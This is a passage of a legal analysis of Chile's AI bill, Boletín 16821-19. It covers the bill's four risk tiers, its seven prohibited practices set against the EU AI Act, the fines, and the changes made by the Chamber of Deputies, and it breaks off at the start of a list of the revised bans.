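# Risk tiers and prohibited AI practices in Chile's AI bill (Boletín 16821-19)

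## The four risk tiers in the government's bill of May 2024

Boletín 16821-19 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in Chile. President Gabriel Boric's government sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024. It is not yet law, and the Senate is still working on it. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) reports that a new government filed an amendment in the Senate on 4 December 2026 to replace the text.

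The bill has three versions, and a statement about one may not hold for the others. The May 2024 text, with 31 permanent articles, is the original. The Chamber text is what the deputies passed and sent to the Senate, and the 2026 substitute is the amendment of 4 December. The four risk tiers date from the original, and the present government wants to drop them. Two months before the amendment arrived, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) described it as a text without risk categories.

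A Chilean bill begins as either a message from the president or a motion from members of Congress. In the first chamber, a committee hears experts, and members vote on whether to legislate on the subject at all (approval in general) before they debate the articles one by one. The second chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the bill, the first chamber votes on the changes, and a joint committee of deputies and senators tries to resolve any remaining disagreements. The president then signs the bill or returns it with objections.

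The bill has finished its first stage, in the Chamber of Deputies. The government filed amendments five times during that stage, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), an analysis by two law professors and a mathematician at Chile's Universidad Católica. In November 2026 the Senate's science committee voted unanimously for the idea of legislating, although it had not received the amendment it was waiting for from the new government. The bill was then ready for the Senate floor, and CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* gives 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments. If the senators adopt the substitute, the deputies will have to vote again.

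### The deputies' motion of 2023

The government had an earlier bill to draw on. *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Lagomarsino et al., 2023), a motion filed in the Chamber in April 2023 as Boletín 15869-19, was modelled on the European Union's 2021 draft AI law. It defined two classes of risk, unacceptable and high. The first covered four kinds of system. The second covered eleven uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the management of water and electricity supplies, as well as anything else with risks of equal gravity and probability.

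The motion's distinctive feature was a licensing scheme that would have required every developer, provider and user to get authorisation from a National AI Commission before developing, selling, distributing or using an AI system in Chile. The Commission would have had 60 calendar days to approve an application, reject it or return it with comments. Approved applicants would have received a certificate valid for five years, and anyone who substantially modified a system would have had to apply again. The motion defined a user as any person or company that uses an AI system, with no exception for private use, so on a literal reading a student would have needed a certificate to use a chatbot.

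The fine for a breach was 200 UTM, about US$14,000 today. The UTM (unidad tributaria mensual) is the inflation-indexed unit in which Chilean law sets fines. Developing, selling or using an unacceptable-risk system was a crime, with a prison term that Chile's penal code sets at five years and a day to ten years.

The motion left the Commission's design incomplete. Under Chile's constitution, only the president can propose creating public bodies, and the deputies admitted in their recitals that, to keep the motion admissible, they had cut the parts on which ministry the Commission would answer to and who would sit on it. A presidential message is not subject to this restriction. The motion did lead to a long debate. ICARE's *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the slides that science minister Aisén Etcheverry showed in May 2024, reports about 100 experts over eight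 months of hearings and lists those hearings among the sources of the government's bill. Congress later merged the motion with the government's bill.

### What the bill took from the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 scales obligations to risk. It bans a short list of practices, allows high-risk systems onto the market under conditions, requires disclosure for a further group and leaves most other systems alone. The opening message of Chile's May 2024 bill, *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), summarises the European tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and adopts a similar approach for Chile.

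The May 2024 text borrows much more from the European law than the four labels. Like that law, it distinguishes the provider, who develops a system to put on the market or into service, from the deployer (implementador), who uses it. The term "operator" covers both, along with importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The text also follows the European law in applying to providers and deployers abroad, in this case whenever someone uses their system's output in Chile. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), Etcheverry defends the resemblance by arguing that the proposal fits well with the rules of the countries with which Chile exchanges technology.

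The May 2024 bill omits two large parts of the EU law. One is the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that can write, translate and code. The EU law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken 10²⁵ floating-point operations or more, as Amunátegui and colleagues explain. The other is the set of checks that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale.

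### The test for each tier

Article 5 of the May 2024 text sorts the uses of AI systems into four groups:

- Unacceptable risk: systems incompatible with respect for fundamental rights. No one may market them or put them into service. Article 6 lists seven such practices, from subliminal manipulation to inferring emotions at work.
- High risk: autonomous systems, or safety components of products, that can harm people's health and safety, their fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights, especially if they fail or if someone misuses them.
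- Limited risk: systems whose interaction with people creates a non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error.
- No evident risk: every other system.

Much therefore depends on how Article 3 defines "significant". It defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm to natural persons, their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the severity of that harm. A "significant risk" results from the combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its capacity to affect one or several people.

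That second definition lists things to consider but gives no threshold or weights, so it can't be used to decide whether a rare but grave harm to one person outranks a mild and frequent harm to thousands. The two definitions also fit the tiers imperfectly. "Risk" covers only harm to people, while the high-risk tier includes harm to the environment. And because the limited tier covers only small risks of manipulation, deception or error, a system that poses a modest risk to someone's health and has no contact with the public falls into the group with "no evident risk", even when that risk is evident. Amunátegui and colleagues report that Amazon, among others, told the deputies that the concepts of unacceptable and high risk were too broad, and the bill's wording supports that complaint at least for high risk.

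Article 4 requires all operators, including those with systems in the lowest tier, to observe eight general principles, such as human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. But the bill sets no fine for ignoring them.

### What a high-risk system must do

Article 7 tightens the test of Article 5. A system counts as high-risk when it presents a significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumers' rights, whether it is a safety component of a product or the product itself. Such systems stay legal as long as they meet the seven rules of Article 8:

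- (a) Risk management. The operator assesses the system's risks in a continuous cycle over its whole life, with periodic reviews, and plans for failures. A company that already runs a risk procedure can fold this one into it.
- (b) Data governance. This rule applies where developers train a model on data. Their handling of the data must suit the system's context and purpose, as far as that is technically possible.
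- (c) Technical documentation. It must be intelligible and must demonstrate that the system complies with the law.
- (d) Records. The system needs the capacity to log information and security events while it runs.
- (e) Transparency. Operators and the people for whom the system is meant should reasonably understand how it works, and operators must have the means to interpret its output.
- (f) Human oversight. The design must let technically trained people supervise the system, in proportion to its risks. Oversight has to guard against misuse that is reasonably foreseeable as well as against harm from normal use.
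- (g) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers build security in from the design stage, and the system performs consistently throughout its life.

These requirements fall under almost the same headings as those the EU law sets for high-risk systems. The 2023 motion had a comparable list of nine, including a dedicated button for starting, interrupting and switching off the system. The motion's Commission would have checked compliance with the list before granting authorisation. Under the May 2024 text, the company is responsible for ensuring its own compliance, and Chile's Personal Data Protection Agency, which the text makes the enforcer, can demand information from it later.

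One weakness of Article 8 is that it attaches most of its rules to "high-risk AI systems" and rarely to a person. If a Chilean bank buys a scoring tool from a foreign developer, the article does not specify whether the bank, as deployer, or the developer, as provider, is responsible for documentation and human oversight. A later regulation must set the minimum content of each rule and could perhaps divide these duties too. Article 8 also allows different standards according to the type and size of the operator, with small firms in mind.

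If a high-risk system on the market breaks these rules, Article 9 requires the operator to immediately deactivate, withdraw or recall it, with help from its technology supplier where appropriate. The operator must already have planned these measures as part of the risk management under rule (a). Under Article 10, deployers monitor the system after the sale by collecting and analysing data on its performance over its useful life, so that operators can tell whether it still complies. The EU law gives that job to the provider, who usually knows the system better than the deployer does.

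### The transparency duty for limited risk

The only duty for limited-risk systems is to let people know that they are dealing with a machine. Article 11 states this duty in general terms, and Article 12 adds that the system, its provider or its user should inform people clearly, intelligibly and in good time.

The transparency duty is weakly worded, however. The bill says providers and deployers "procurarán" (shall endeavour) to meet it, whereas Lagomarsino's motion used "garantizarán" (shall guarantee) and applied the duty to every system that interacts with people, whatever its risk. The May 2024 text sets a fine for breaching the duty, but a company that tried and failed to inform its customers would have a decent argument that it had complied. The motion also required a warning on realistic synthetic images, sound and video, which has no equivalent in Articles 11 and 12.

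The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system does not apply where the circumstances make this obvious. It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses those systems to report offences.

### Who decides which tier a system belongs to

Congress decides what belongs in the top tier, because the bill itself lists the seven prohibited practices. Article 30 leaves the lists for the high-risk and limited-risk tiers to a regulation issued by the Ministry of Science. Under Article 15, a new Technical Advisory Council on AI proposes these lists using the bill's criteria and updates its proposal at least every two years. The minister or a delegate chairs the council. Eight other members represent government bodies, and the minister appoints the remaining seven: three academics, two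 industry representatives and two civil society representatives. The bill does not require the minister to accept the council's proposals.

Etcheverry told Radio Nuevo Mundo that "instead of requiring that technologies go through a certification process", the government had chosen to let companies classify their own systems against the list. This is the opposite approach to the 2023 motion. It saves the state from reviewing all software in the country, but the state learns about a wrong classification only after the system is in use. The articles contain no procedure for self-classification and no duty to register the result or explain it to anyone. Companies classify their own systems simply because the bill doesn't require a licence.

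The lists probably limit which systems the rules cover. Article 30 describes the listed systems as those to which the rules of Articles 8 and 11 "will be applicable". On that wording, a system that meets the test of Article 7 but is not on the list would not be subject to the seven rules. A two-year update cycle is slow for a technology that changes from month to month, although the council may act sooner.

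The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the regulation. If the law were published in October, the bans would apply in January, while the lists might not appear until nine months later. One transitional clause seems intended to suspend the rules that depend on the regulation until it is issued, but it refers to the regulation "of Article 25", an article about fines.

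### Exclusions and fines

Under Article 2, the May 2024 bill does not apply to AI systems for national defence, which the Ministry of Defence would identify in a confidential resolution. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, provided that they respect fundamental rights, but it does cover tests in real conditions.

The third exemption covers components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. Oddly, this proviso omits prohibited systems, so on a literal reading an open-source component of a prohibited system stays exempt, although the ban would still apply to the system as a whole. The bill also doesn't cover private users, since its definition of a deployer excludes them.

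Article 24 grades infractions by tier, and Article 25 sets the maximum fines. The table converts them at 72,802 pesos to the UTM and 1,027.82 pesos to the dollar, the rates in the market data beside Olmos and Rivera's article of December 2026.

| Infraction (May 2024 text) | Maximum fine | Pesos | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious: putting into service or using an unacceptable-risk system | 20,000 UTM | 1,456 million | 1.42 million |
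| Serious: breaking the Article 8 rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM | 728 million | 708,000 |
| Minor: breaching the transparency duty for limited-risk systems | 5,000 UTM | 364 million | 354,000 |

The bill's top fine is a hundred times the basic fine in the 2023 motion, but the bill drops the motion's prison term. The maximum fines are fixed amounts that do not rise with a company's turnover. The Agency sets each fine within these limits by weighing the operator's size and annual sales, how long the infraction lasted, how many people it affected, and what the operator did to limit the damage and cooperate.

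The bill's list of punishable breaches is incomplete. Article 5 bans marketing a prohibited system, but Article 24 lists only putting it into service and using it, so a seller whose product no one has used yet may owe no fine. The duties to withdraw a faulty system and to monitor it after sale also have no fine of their own.

### Three systems under the May 2024 text

Suppose a company in Santiago runs a music app and uses one AI system to recommend songs, another to answer customers' questions and a third to screen job applicants' CVs.

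The recommender is easy to classify as no evident risk. It is not on the list of prohibited practices, a bad suggestion doesn't harm anyone's health or rights, and Radio Nuevo Mundo gives film and song recommendations as an example of this tier. The company only has to follow the general principles. The ministry might still use the regulation to put some recommenders on the limited-risk list, because they interact with people and make errors.

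The chatbot looks like limited risk. The government's own example was a public-service chatbot that answers questions within its remit, and a commercial one that explains subscription plans is hardly different. The company should try to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, unless that is already obvious. If the chatbot also decides who gets a refund, it could damage consumers' rights, which count under Article 7, and someone would have to judge whether the risk is significant. The company can't determine that from the articles, so it would have to look at the ministry's list.

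The government gave the filtering of job applications as its example of a high-risk use, but the word "recruitment" does not appear in Articles 5 to 8. The 2023 motion put recruitment in the law itself, while the May 2024 text leaves it to the regulation. Once the regulation lists it, the seven rules apply, with a fine of up to 10,000 UTM for breaking them. Until then, a company that screens CVs has a strong indication from the minister that its system is high-risk, but it must apply the test to itself and has an obvious interest in a low score.

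A single language model could power the chatbot, the CV screener and the recommender. Amunátegui and colleagues argue that such general models make it impossible to classify risk by function. That seems too strong for the company in Santiago, because Article 5 classifies uses and the company knows how it uses each system. The argument is stronger for the model's developer, who may not know that a customer in Chile is using it to sort CVs.

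## The AI practices the 2024 bill would prohibit

Article 6 of the May 2024 text would prohibit seven kinds of AI system, lettered (a) to (g). No amount of documentation or human oversight would make these systems lawful, and only (a), (c) and (e) have exceptions. The government justified the prohibitions in the bill's opening message, issued by the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, arguing that some uses of AI threaten ethical and legal values so seriously that they are incompatible with the legal order.

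Most of the bill's prohibitions have counterparts in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, though in a different order. RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces the eight bans that the EU adopted in 2024. The EU has since added two more bans, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026 according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

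| Article 6 (May 2024 text) | Exception | Closest EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Subliminal manipulation | Authorised therapy, with consent | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities; harming honour, integrity or sexual development | None | Exploiting vulnerabilities; sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
| (c) Biometric categorisation from sensitive data | Authorised therapy, with consent | Inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data |
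| (d) Generic social scoring | None | Social scoring |
| (e) Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces | Police and criminal prosecution bodies | The same technique, but only when police use it |
| (f) Untargeted scraping of facial images | None | Almost identical |
| (g) Inferring emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools | None | Inferring emotions in workplaces and schools |

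European practice so far offers little help with borderline cases. The EU's original eight bans have applied since February 2025 and been enforceable since that August, but by February 2026 no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### (a) Subliminal manipulation

Letter (a) covers a system if it uses techniques that the affected people cannot perceive, its aim or direct effect is to induce them to do something, and what they do damages their own physical or mental health. For example, a music app might hide spoken prompts under its songs, too faint for listeners to notice, to make them stop eating. The app would meet all three conditions if a listener stopped eating and their health suffered.

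If the same prompts made listeners spend their savings on concert tickets, the damage would be financial, and letter (a) would not apply unless the loss also made them ill. The EU ban covers significant harm of any kind, to the person or to others, and the harm need only be reasonably likely. It also covers techniques that people perceive but that deliberately manipulate or deceive them. The Chilean ban is stricter in one respect, since it sets no minimum level of harm.

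The government said it was concerned that AI can manipulate people through techniques they are not conscious of. This concern explains the first condition, but not why only harm to health should count.

Authorised therapeutic uses are exempt. The people exposed, or their legal representatives, must give informed, specific and express consent, and the system needs a health permit where the law requires one. Under these conditions, a clinic could use imperceptible sounds to treat a phobia.

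### (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities, and harm to honour or sexual development

The first half of letter (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability of a person or a specific group. The ban would apply only if the system aims to substantially alter their behaviour or limit their will, and causes actual or potential harm to them or to someone else. Age, physical or mental capacity, social or economic situation and known personality traits count as vulnerabilities. The government described the likely harm as physical or psychological, but the article has no such limit, so financial harm also counts.

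A clear case is a betting app that identifies users with signs of addiction and offers them a bonus whenever they try to stop. Advertising expensive loans to people already in debt is harder to classify. The advertiser exploits their economic situation and the potential harm is obvious, but the advertiser could argue that it only wants to sell loans.

That reply is stronger in Chile than in Europe. The EU ban applies if either the aim or the effect of the system is to distort behaviour materially, whereas letter (b) mentions only the aim. An advertising algorithm that learns by itself that indebted people click most often might therefore escape the Chilean ban. The EU ban is narrower in other respects, because it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it requires significant harm.

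The second half of letter (b) adds systems that "are harmful and/or affect" people's honour, integrity and free development of sexuality, particularly those of children and adolescents. The government's reason was that children are especially vulnerable in digital settings and that the state has to protect them. The obvious target is an app that turns a photo of a classmate into a nude. The bill does not cover private use, so the ban would apply to whoever supplies the app, not to a pupil who makes the picture at home.

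This half does not require the system to exploit a vulnerability or have any particular aim, and its wording covers much more than sexual images. For example, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person affects that person's honour. Because of the "or", one could even argue that the bill prohibits any harmful system. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave very little in the high-risk tier, but the sentence badly needs redrafting.

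The EU had no comparable ban until 2026, and its version is much more precise. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prohibits systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans in two situations:

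- The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

A deployer breaks the new EU bans only by using a system for that purpose. The recitals give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The provider of a general image generator in Europe therefore knows roughly what it has to do. Letter (b) of the Chilean bill doesn't take safeguards into account. But its wording would cover a chatbot that draws a 13-year-old into a sexual text conversation, which the new EU bans probably don't.

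### (c) Biometric categorisation

Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups, or inferring their traits, from biometric data such as a face or a voice. Letter (c) prohibits it when a system classifies and identifies people by sensitive personal data, or works from an inference about such data, and this leads to detrimental or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. The bill doesn't define sensitive data, so the definition in Chile's data protection law would presumably apply. Letter (c) has the same exception for therapy as letter (a).

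The government justified the ban as a way to protect privacy, prevent abuses such as identity fraud, avoid discrimination and make sure that people consent to the use of their data. A nightclub that used a door camera to guess visitors' ethnicity and turned some of them away would clearly break the ban.

Even if nobody is treated badly as a result, the EU ban prohibits inferring any of a closed list of traits: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. For example, a shop may not guess customers' sexual orientation from their faces to choose which advertisement to show. Under the May 2024 text, a customer would have to show that seeing a different advertisement was detrimental or discriminatory, which may be difficult even though the intrusion is the same.

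The Chilean bill is stricter on the police than the EU ban, which exempts biometric categorisation in law enforcement. Letter (c) of the bill has no such exemption.

### (d) Generic social scoring

Letter (d) covers systems meant to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, socioeconomic level, or known or inferred personal characteristics, where the resulting score leads to detrimental or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. The government was concerned about equality before the law, particularly discrimination in access to goods and services.

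A municipality would be engaging in social scoring on any definition if it scored its residents on unpaid fines, neighbours' complaints and social media posts, and moved those with low scores to the back of the queue for housing. Credit scoring is harder to classify. A bank that uses AI to rate applicants by income and employment classifies them by socioeconomic level, and a refusal or a higher interest rate is detrimental to the applicant. The word "unjustifiably" qualifies only "discriminatory", so on a literal reading a detrimental decision is enough for the prohibition to apply, even if the bank can justify it.

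The government is unlikely to have meant to outlaw credit scoring, which the deputies' 2023 motion had classed as high-risk. The bank has two good arguments that the ban does not cover it. The title of letter (d) refers to "generic" scoring, which suggests a general rating of a person used for many purposes, and the government's message describes the problem as "unjust or discriminatory" treatment. But neither argument rests on the operative words of the ban. A welfare office that ranks households by income and denies a benefit to the better-off would have the same problem.

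The EU text avoids most of this difficulty. Its ban applies only if the system evaluates people over a period of time and the score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must also either occur in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. A bank that judges a loan application on relevant financial data would normally not treat the applicant in either way.

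### (e) Real-time remote biometric identification

Letter (e) prohibits systems that analyse video images in publicly accessible spaces and use real-time remote biometric identification. Several definitions in Article 3 determine its scope:

- The system identifies people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, and the deployer doesn't know in advance whether a given person is in it.
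- The capture, the comparison and the identification happen without significant delay.
- The space can be private property, as long as the public can enter, even with a ticket or a limit on numbers.

A supermarket that compares every customer's face with a list of known shoplifters breaks the ban. If it stored the footage and searched it the next day, letter (e) would not apply, because the identification would no longer be in real time. An office door that checks an employee's face against a photo the employee supplied is also outside the ban, because the bill treats that as biometric verification.

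The ban does not apply when only public security authorities and criminal prosecution bodies use the system, in accordance with the law, to prevent, investigate, detect or punish "crímenes o simples delitos" or to carry out criminal penalties. Chilean law divides offences into these two classes and a third, "faltas", so the exception covers everything except petty offences. It also covers protection against threats to public security. The bill itself requires no warrant and sets no limit on the time, area or number of people scanned. The police could therefore run live face recognition at a football club's gates to look for someone wanted for theft, although the club could not use the same cameras to keep out banned fans.

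The EU rule starts from the opposite end. It prohibits live identification by the police, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

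Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance or, in an emergency, receive the request within 24 hours. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, though in an emergency they can register it afterwards. None of this applies to the supermarket, because the EU ban covers only law enforcement. Private uses of biometric data fall under data protection law.

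The government justified letter (e) by the dangers of unauthorised data processing and of mass surveillance that undermines fundamental rights. The danger of unauthorised processing supports a ban on private companies, but the danger of mass surveillance is hard to reconcile with the exception for the police, who are the body most able to watch a whole city at once.

The EU's own compromise was contested. The Parliament approved its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). That position supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The final EU law departed from that position, and Chile's exemption for police departs from it further.

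### (f) Untargeted scraping of facial images

The ban on facial image scraping is the shortest and the closest to its European model. It covers systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted extraction of facial images from the internet or closed-circuit television. It applies even if no one is harmed, and it has no exceptions. The government pointed out that such systems take people's data without their consent and give them no transparency or control.

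The ban clearly covers a company that downloads millions of profile photos to sell a search engine for faces, but not one that trains an image generator on photos from the web, many of which show faces, because the second company is not building a facial recognition database. The bill would also make such training easier by adding a copyright exception for the statistical analysis of large collections of text, sound and images.

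The exemption for police in letter (e) applies only to that letter. As Article 6 is worded, detectives could compare live video with a database of wanted people but could not use a system to build that database by scraping social media. It is less clear whether they could search a database that a foreign company had already built this way, since letter (f) describes only systems that create or expand such databases.

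### (g) Inferring emotions

Letter (g) prohibits systems that infer a person's emotions in the enforcement of criminal law and procedure, border management, workplaces and educational centres. The government worried about errors and the rights of the people being assessed, and warned that such systems could become a means of physical or psychological coercion.

The EU ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so only the Chilean ban would prohibit using cameras to detect nervous travellers at passport control or software to read a suspect's emotions during questioning. Both bans would stop a call centre from using AI to score how cheerful its staff sound.

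The EU also makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the May 2024 text does not. Suppose a mining company monitors the drivers of its largest trucks for signs of panic or rage, so that it can take over before an accident. The company could rely on the safety exception in the EU, but under the Chilean text it would have to argue that the system detects a physical state, such as a racing pulse, and does not infer an emotion.

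Article 3 defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data to detect emotions, thoughts, moods or intentions. The ban in letter (g) doesn't use that term and refers instead to systems that "infer the emotions" of a person. The ban may therefore cover software that looks for anger in employees' emails, even though it uses no biometric data. On the same reading, the ban might not cover a lie detector at the border if its maker can show that the device infers intentions and not emotions.

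### Predicting crime

The EU prohibits systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Article 6 of the Chilean bill has no equivalent. Article 3 defines profiling to include predictions about a person's reliability and behaviour, but none of the seven bans uses the term.

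Letter (d) might cover part of this gap. A police force might rate young men by their neighbourhood, income and friends, and then stop those with high scores. It would be classifying them by social behaviour and socioeconomic level and treating them worse as a result, and letter (d) has no exemption for police. But the force could use the bank's argument and say that a crime forecast is a specific score, not a "generic" one. If that argument succeeds, the system would be at most high-risk, and therefore permitted.

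The government conceded in its message that its list did not cover every harmful use of AI. Adding an eighth ban would take a new law. Magliona Markovicth (2024), in *Proyecto de ley que regula la inteligencia artificial en Chile*, raised the concern that the bill may be rigid as the technology changes. The EU has the same problem with its own list and needed an amending regulation to deal with nudification apps. The usual defence of requiring a new law is that a legislature should decide on bans backed by heavy fines.

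### Which acts the bill forbids

Each EU ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, except the ban on live identification, which covers only use. In the bill's May 2024 text, the acts that Article 5 prohibits differ slightly from those subject to fines under Article 24.

| Act | Does Article 5 prohibit it? | Does Article 24 fine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Yes | No |
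| Putting into service | Yes | Yes |
| Using | No | Yes |

Article 3 defines putting into service as supplying a system for its first use in Chile, directly by the deployer or for the supplier's own use. A seller who delivers an emotion-scoring tool to a Chilean employer has therefore probably put it into service and can be fined. The fine does not apply to a seller who has only advertised the tool or delivered it to a distributor.

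Users have the opposite problem, because Article 24 names use as a very serious infraction but Article 5 doesn't prohibit it. An employer that buys an ordinary video analysis tool and adapts it to read its workers' emotions could argue that the Agency can't fine it for something Article 5 doesn't prohibit. The Agency would answer that naming use as an infraction is enough to prohibit it. The Agency has the better argument, but a company facing the maximum fine would litigate the point.

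The mismatch looks like a drafting error. In its message, the government described Article 5 as prohibiting the *use* of unacceptable-risk systems, and it described letters (e) and (f) as covering all three acts. Naming all three acts in both articles would fix it.

A fine doesn't compensate the victim of a prohibited system, but Article 28 allows the victim to sue the operator for damages and for an end to the harmful conduct. Diez Ringele (2024), in *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, criticises this remedy because it depends on fault, while "operator" covers everyone from the developer to the user. A worker wronged by an emotion-scoring system would have to prove which of them was at fault, and the bill contains no presumption of fault or causation. He proposes keeping fault-based liability but giving victims access to the companies' evidence and, once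 they have shown fault, a presumption that it caused the harm.

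## How the Chamber of Deputies changed the tiers and the bans

The Chamber of Deputies kept all four risk tiers but cut the bill from 31 permanent articles in ten titles to 18 in six. It limited the high-risk tier to threats to fundamental rights, added a duty to label synthetic content, and removed the council that would have proposed which systems count as risky.

### From the merger to the floor vote

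By 1 August 2024, Congress had merged the government's bill with the deputies' 2023 motion, according to the legislative fact sheet *Inteligencia Artificial* (Facultad de Medicina UC, 2024). The Chamber's science committee had not yet reported on the merged bill. Four of the committee's 13 members, including its president, Eric Aedo, had signed the motion.

The committee had approved the bill by June 2025, according to minutes of a meeting at Santiago's chamber of commerce (CCS, *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo JUNIO 2025*, 2025). The full Chamber approved it on 4 August 2025 and returned it to the committee, the news site The Sociable reported. This was probably the approval in general, after which a bill normally goes back to committee so that members can work through the amendments. It was still there on 30 September, according to a law firm's note (ECIJA, *AI bill moves forward in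 Chile*, 2025). The Chamber passed the bill on 13 October 2025, according to a database of digital regulation (Digital Policy Alert, *Chamber of Deputies passed Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems, including design requirements*).

One round of government amendments, filed in August 2025, had little to do with risk. CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that these amendments aligned the bill with the National Data Centres Plan and recognised the state's role in building AI infrastructure. The revised bill also calls for AI literacy programmes.

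### The Supreme Court's opinion of June 2024

Chile's Congress must consult the Supreme Court on bills that affect the powers of the courts. The Court's reply of 21 June 2024, *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*, summarises the tiers, the seven bans and the fines without objecting to any of them, but the Chamber had asked only about Article 27, which covers challenges to the Agency's decisions.

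Under that article, a company that the Agency had fined for running a prohibited system could go to the court of appeals in its own district within 15 working days. The court could suspend the decision if it threatened irreparable damage, and could then uphold, change or cancel the fine. The Supreme Court approved of most of this, but suggested several changes:

- The company should be able to choose between the court where the Agency made the decision and the court where the decision took effect.
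- A company whose complaint has formal defects should get a chance to correct them.
- The bill should specify what kind of appeal lies to the Supreme Court. The Court preferred to allow only cassation, which is a review for legal and procedural errors.

The Court was also concerned, more generally, that Chile already has about 100 procedures for challenging administrative decisions, each with its own rules. It wants to unify them.

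The Court commented on civil liability without being asked. It supported letting victims of AI systems sue under Chile's summary procedure, because that is faster than an ordinary trial. It didn't discuss the harder problem of how a victim would prove fault.

### The four tiers in the Chamber text

Article 6 of the Chamber text, which Amunátegui and colleagues quote in full, replaces the old Article 5. Every tier now consists of uses, whereas three of the four tiers in the May 2024 text consisted of systems, even though that text presented them as a classification of uses.

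| Provision | May 2024 text | Chamber text |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk: forbidden acts | Placing on the market, putting into service | The same, plus distribution |
| High risk: what the tier protects | Health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, consumers' rights | Fundamental rights |
| Limited risk | Non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error | Unchanged |
| No evident risk | Everything else | Unchanged |
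| Synthetic content | No labelling duty | Duty to label or disclose |
| Technical Advisory Council | Proposes the high-risk and limited-risk lists | Deleted |
| Highest fine | 20,000 UTM | Unchanged |

The new definition of high risk covers uses that present a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone misuses it. This change is smaller than it looks in the table. Chile's constitution protects life, physical integrity, health and the right to live in an unpolluted environment, so most threats to health and many to the environment still count. Consumers' rights mostly come from ordinary legislation, so the Santiago company's chatbot that decides who gets a refund would be harder to classify as high-risk than before. The company's CV screener could still discriminate against applicants and would probably stay in the tier.

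The duties for high-risk systems look much the same as in the original bill. Digital Policy Alert lists continuous risk management, data governance, security standards, technical documentation and logging, all of which were in the May 2024 text. It lists human control and understandable output as requirements for AI systems in general, which matches the original bill's general principles.

The deputies left the definitions of the two lowest tiers alone, so a modest risk to health can still count as "no evident risk".

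The labelling duty resembles the one in the 2023 motion, but CADE Project reports that the Chamber's version also covers text. Providers must label material as synthetic or disclose that it has been artificially altered. A company that uses a language model to write its product descriptions might therefore have to label them.

Article 6 also defines "use" broadly, to include developing, testing and validating a system, distributing it, placing it on the market, putting it into service, and "any activity" that an operator carries out. Under this definition, a developer "uses" a language model while still training it, before anyone knows what customers will do with it.

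### What happened to the seven bans

Article 6 prohibits the distribution, marketing and putting into service of systems "intended for" the unacceptable uses in Article 7. Adding distribution extends the ban to a reseller of a system that another company first brought to Chile. Because of the word "intended", the maker of a general tool can argue that it did not design the tool to read workers' emotions, even if a customer uses it that way. An employer who adapts an ordinary video tool for that purpose might also escape the ban. The bill defines "use" broadly, but Article 6 names only three prohibited acts, and the employer could argue that it did none of them.

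Accounts of the Chamber text describe three of the original seven bans:

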